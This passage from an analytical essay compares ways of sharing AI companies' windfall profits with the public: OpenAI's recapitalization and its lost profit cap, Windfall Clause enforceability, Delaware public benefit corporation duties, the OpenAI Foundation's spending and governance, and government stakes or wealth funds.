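- **The warrant.** It would add to the foundation's share in the $10 trillion case. To match the cap, however, it would have to bring the foundation's holding to 90% of the company.
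- **Order of payment.** If the company paid out $200 billion a year and investors came first, the nonprofit would wait five years for its first dollar under the cap. With the stake it would receive $52 billion a year from the start.
- **The rising cap.** If the reported 20% annual increase applied to every investor and compounded, a *C* of $1 trillion would become about $6.2 trillion after ten years. The nonprofit's share of a $10 trillion yield would then be $3.8 trillion, not much more than the stake provides. After fifteen years it would be zero.

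If the 2023 reports were right, much of the cap OpenAI described in 2019 was already due to disappear, yet critics usually compare the new stake with that original cap.

### Was the nonprofit fairly paid?

Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, argued that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." Its old claim might one day have been worth trillions, but it could not pay for medical research or AI safety work in the meantime. According to the tax filing, the nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. If the main danger comes with AGI's arrival, $130 billion beforehand might do more good than $9 trillion afterward. The foundation also gains from even modest success. If investors really would not fund a capped company, the old claim might have ended up worthless.

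But in the $10 trillion example, removing the cap would have to raise the company's value to roughly $35 trillion, about three and a half times as much, before the nonprofit's 26% stake was worth the $9 trillion it had given up.

Critics argue that a comparison based on ordinary success misses the cap's purpose, which was to insure against one company capturing much of the world's wealth. In their view, the public had little need of the money in a modest success but would need it badly if AI made most human work worthless, which is when 26% falls furthest short of the old claim. The new terms leave up to 74% of such a windfall to investors and employees, with no limit on the amount.

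Mowshowitz puts the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion, and perhaps more than $500 billion. He cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps would have limited investors to about $272 billion, though he thinks this was too low even when Levine made it. If *C* is $272 billion, the break-even point is about $368 billion, well below OpenAI's valuation. The nonprofit's old claim on a company worth $500 billion would have been at least $228 billion, so accepting $130 billion in shares would have cost it about $100 billion, before counting the warrant. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the loss would be about $470 billion. But if *C* was $500 billion or more, the same method gives no minimum loss, and any loss depends on the odds of OpenAI becoming much more valuable.

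Outsiders cannot determine whether the nonprofit received fair value for its old rights, because OpenAI did not publish the caps. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the board, which approved the terms unanimously. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the agreement with California's attorney general, the board represents that the recapitalization is fair, and the attorney general relies on OpenAI's representations. Not For Private Gain sensibly proposed testing whether the stake and warrant together match the expected value of the nonprofit's old rights, using the projections OpenAI gave its investors. The group thought a match unlikely and would count the deal as a loss for the public without one, but it called the overall outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan.

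The group also worried that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favor speed over caution. The 15-year deadline does create that incentive, but the old cap gave the nonprofit an even larger stake in extreme success, since it would have received every dollar above the limit.

### What this means for a Windfall Clause

OpenAI's nonprofit was the only party entitled to returns above the cap, and it also controlled the company that owed them. Its board could give up the claim as part of reorganizing the business, provided that regulators and investors accepted this. Jan Leike feared that a company that signed a Windfall Clause would find a loophole or outspend its opponents in court, but OpenAI did not have to do either. Under a Windfall Clause, the company would owe the money to an outside distributor and could not cancel the debt without the distributor's consent.

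The episode is therefore poor evidence about whether courts would enforce a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a Delaware court would be very unlikely to block the payments, even if directors had breached their duties by promising them, because blocking them would harm an innocent third party. They cite a dispute over the sale of the energy company El Paso to Kinder Morgan. The judge thought the shareholders who objected would probably win on the merits, but refused to rewrite the merger agreement because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to the new terms.

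An outside distributor would still face the kind of pressure that OpenAI's nonprofit faced. The 2020 report acknowledges that a signatory might resist the clause more strongly as very high profits come closer. Investors could refuse to fund the company until the distributor released it from the clause, just as OpenAI's investors made their funding conditional on a conversion. The distributor could say no, but it might also decide, much as Taylor did, that valuable shares today are better than a larger claim that may never pay, and it could be right. The contract could guard against a bad bargain by forbidding any release until an independent appraiser had published a valuation of what the distributor would give up and what it would receive.

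## Benefit corporations, foundations or governments as holders of the public's share

The main alternatives to a Windfall Clause rely on the duties of the company's directors, on a foundation that owns part of the company, or on governments.

### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

The case for relying on PBC status is that the public can gain from what an AI company does as well as from what it gives away. Directors who are allowed to weigh the public interest in every decision can keep prices low, offer free access and pay for research long before the company has profits to donate. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* lists a personal AGI for everyone on Earth among the company's goals, and its central question is how to make advanced AI abundant and affordable.

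Cheap AI is a benefit, and buyers may get most of the gains in a competitive market. But whether a public benefit corporation would have to share windfall profits depends on its legal duties.

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter does not specify how much weight directors must give stockholders, those the company affects and its stated public benefit. It also does not require a PBC to give away any of its profits. The public benefit can be scientific or technological, so a company can pursue it entirely by building and selling products.

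The people a benefit corporation is supposed to benefit cannot force its directors to balance the public benefit against profit. Directors owe them no duty, and only stockholders can sue. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. For a company worth $1 trillion, a listing would lower the minimum holding from $20 billion to $2 million. A charity might then be able to afford enough shares to sue, but it would probably lose. Directors meet their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

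A Delaware court ruled on these duties for the first time in July 2026. A private PBC had raised money from two existing investors on terms that would increase their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value for stockholders, but the court held that PBC directors must balance all three interests. It dismissed the claims, also finding that the plaintiffs had not made an adequate case that the directors were uninformed or self-interested. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that such boards should have "significant protection and flexibility." Their law firm is listed on the cover of Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public.

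A public benefit corporation (PBC) could sign a Windfall Clause more easily than an ordinary company. An ordinary company's board has to justify the clause by its benefit to stockholders, while a PBC's board can also consider the good the donations would do. However, the law gives the same protection to a PBC board that donates nothing.

PBC status is not permanent either. Delaware used to require a supermajority of stockholders to approve converting to or from a PBC, but dropped that rule in 2020, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Unless a company's charter sets a higher bar, an ordinary majority of stockholders can now turn it into a conventional corporation.

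On October 26, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. Together with employees, the founders can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a role in choosing the board. The people who decide how to balance profit against the public benefit will therefore include some of those with the most to gain from profit. Under Delaware law, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

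The directors would also have a defensible reason to postpone donations. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. A board could conclude in good faith, year after year, that spending on computing power serves the mission better than donating does.

Anthropic plans to commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which is more than the statute requires. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that all the co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. The donations could be large, but the pledges are personal. They do not cover outside investors' profits, and the company would owe nothing if a founder broke the pledge.

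### The OpenAI Foundation's first year

A foundation that owns part of a company does not have to persuade the company's board to donate. Supporters argue that if the foundation also controls the company, its income and mission are both secure. OpenAI (2025) made this case in a letter to California's attorney general, writing that keeping the public benefit corporation (PBC) under the nonprofit's direction would ensure that charitable funding was "commensurate with the PBC's revenues and profits."

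The foundation's wealth has grown with the company. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all that money bought new shares, the foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22%, but its value rose to about $190 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). This estimate excludes the warrant.

The OpenAI Foundation's spending does not have to keep pace with the value of its stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which contains the conditions for the restructuring, sets no payout rate. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience" (helping society cope with the problems AI creates). It did not say when the foundation would spend the money, as Not For Private Gain noted at the time. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) did not set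 a deadline either. It announced the foundation's first senior hires, almost five months after the restructuring, and a plan to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, part of which would count toward the $25 billion.

At $1 billion a year, the foundation would need at least 25 years to fulfill that commitment. The planned spending was about 0.5% of the value of its stake. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it is exempt from the US rule that private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would have required about $9.5 billion.

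A slow start is partly excusable, because shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell in large amounts and a handful of new employees could not give away $9.5 billion well. Grantmaking has also sped up. The OpenAI Foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, according to the tax filing described by Slashdot. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars in the eight months to early December 2026. If those eight months began with the March announcement, the foundation approved a year's planned spending about four months early. In August it was hiring for more than 20 positions.

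The foundation might also do more good by waiting, if its shares keep rising. But waiting conflicts with OpenAI's own reason for replacing the profit cap with shares, which was that the nonprofit needed major resources before AGI arrived. Sam Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If having money early justifies giving up a claim that might have been worth trillions, the foundation should spend it soon.

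#### Whose interests the directors serve

The foundation and the company's other owners sometimes have different interests, but nearly the same people make decisions for both. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Until September 2026, Zico Kolter was the only foundation director who did not sit on both. The agreement with California required the foundation to have a second such director within a year, and it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, calls this the bare minimum. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

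The foundation describes itself as a separate corporation that "operates independently." Its legal separation does not resolve a complaint about shared directors. The agreement's remedy is annual training by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on the duties directors owe to each board.

Critics give an example of how the overlap could cost the public money. In June 2026 OpenAI's foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying for their part from company funds. If OpenAI's business spent $100 million on such a project, the foundation would bear about $22 million through its stake. If the foundation pays the whole sum instead, the company's other owners save about $78 million, ignoring taxes. Charity loses money only if the company would otherwise have paid,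 which outsiders cannot easily establish.

Not For Private Gain also credits the foundation with progress. The group thinks the foundation's grant areas fit its mission and approves of its early hires, including Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving. The group even counts the foundation's stake as a benefit of the restructuring, because it lets the nonprofit start spending sooner.

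The public is better protected here than at an ordinary PBC because the foundation's directors owe duties to its mission and its public beneficiaries, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can take them to court. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked California's attorney general to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). An attorney general could challenge a decision that enriched investors at the foundation's expense, but slow giving would be harder to challenge because the agreement sets no schedule.

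The agreement requires OpenAI's business to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. (The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* says every PBC must publish an annual report, but Delaware requires only a statement to stockholders every two years.) OpenAI had not yet published its first report, due around the end of October, when Not For Private Gain reviewed its record in September 2026.

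#### Selling shares without losing control

A stock market listing would make it much easier for the foundation to fund grants by selling shares. OpenAI aims to list by 2027 at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, and Altman has ruled out 2026, according to the investment research firm Sacra.

Selling shares could also weaken the foundation's control. A special class of shares gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, which it would keep if it sold ordinary shares. But shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. If every share carries one vote and the foundation holds 22%, about 86% of the other shares would have to vote for removal. If the foundation cut its stake to 10%, 74% would be enough. The foundation would still choose the replacements, but directors who expected to lose their seats might pay more attention to investors.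 Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the foundation will keep its special powers after a listing.

### Taxes, government stakes and wealth funds

Some people think the public's share should go to governments, which represent the public in a way that no company or foundation does. Governments can also tax every company, including those that would never sign a voluntary pledge, and they have far stronger means of collecting what they are owed than a charity has.

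In their 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxes have a democratic legitimacy that a private contract lacks. But they argued that a Windfall Clause does not need a legislative majority and can send money across borders. Governments usually spend tax revenue on their own populations. The United States, for instance, gave only about 0.2% of its national income in foreign aid in 2024. A well-designed global tax would also send money across borders, but it would need the agreement of many governments, including the companies' home governments.

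The United States already has a large claim on AI profits. If OpenAI earned $100 in taxable profit, the federal corporate tax would take $21. The foundation's 22% stake in the remaining $79 would be worth about $17, so the Treasury's claim is larger on paper. But a company can reduce its taxable profit for years by investing heavily, and the foundation can sell its shares in the meantime.

In July 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had proposed a more direct arrangement, in which several AI companies would each give the federal government a 5% stake. Five percent of the $79 left after tax from each $100 of profit is about $4, so the stake would be worth about as much to the government as an increase in the corporate tax rate from 21% to 25%. Unlike a tax, the stake would have a market value before the company made any profit, and a later Congress could not cancel it by cutting tax rates.

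OpenAI has not explained where its own 5% would come from, and the foundation's loss depends heavily on the source. At a valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion. If the company issued new shares, every owner would be diluted equally, and the foundation would lose about $9.5 billion. If the foundation handed over its own shares, it would lose the full $42.6 billion, and the other investors would lose nothing. Not For Private Gain points out that using the foundation's shares would also give OpenAI an advantage over competitors whose investors had to accept dilution. The public would gain little, because most of the money would move from a charity to the Treasury.

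One objection to government ownership is that it would give regulators a reason to protect the companies' profits, including monopoly profits. The objection has some force, but it also applies to the corporate tax, which already gives the government a larger interest in those profits than a 5% stake would. A stake is different mainly because it is in particular companies, so a government that owned part of OpenAI and Anthropic might treat them better than rivals it did not own.

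The Public Wealth Fund that OpenAI suggested would reduce this problem by spreading its investments, and its direct payments would keep the money out of the general budget. Alaska has a similar fund, built on oil revenue, that has paid residents a yearly dividend for decades. Getting the assets is the hard part, because a fund needs public money to buy shares at market prices unless companies donate them or a law compels companies to hand them over.

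A federal stake would mainly benefit Americans. If the government sold 5% of OpenAI at the March valuation and divided the proceeds equally, each American would receive a one-time payment of about $125. The same sum divided among everyone in the world would be about $5 each. Nothing known about the proposal suggests that people abroad would receive anything. Their own governments could tax what AI companies earn in their countries, but a country where those companies have few customers would collect little, even if it lost many jobs to AI.

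### Where the arrangements differ

The table compares the three alternatives with a Windfall Clause.

| Arrangement | Can anyone enforce payment? | Who decides on the spending? | When does the money flow? | Which countries does it reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBC status | No, because there is no duty to pay | The company's directors | When they choose | Any they choose |
| Foundation with shares | It owns its shares, but OpenAI's has no required payout | The foundation's directors | When it sells shares or receives dividends | Any that its mission covers |
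| Tax or government stake | Yes for a tax; a stake is the government's property once transferred | Elected governments | A tax when there are taxable profits; a stake through dividends or sales | Mainly the country that collects it |
| Windfall Clause | Yes, if the contract holds up in court | The distributor | Mostly after profits pass 1% of gross world product | Any named in the contract |

People who expect AI to disrupt work soon have reason to prefer a foundation or a tax, since both can pay out when profits are ordinary. Those who worry most about a single company capturing much of the world economy have more reason to prefer the windfall clause, because its rates rise with profits, while an ownership stake stays the same size or shrinks.

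Larks worries that a windfall clause would let executives direct a vast fund. That concern applies more strongly to a public benefit corporation, where the directors control any giving, and to a foundation that shares most of its directors with the company. An elected government is more accountable, but only to its own voters.

OpenAI combines most of these arrangements. It is a public benefit corporation, a foundation controls it and owns part of it, and it is subject to corporate tax. Yet people outside the United States have no enforceable claim on its profits beyond what their own governments can tax.
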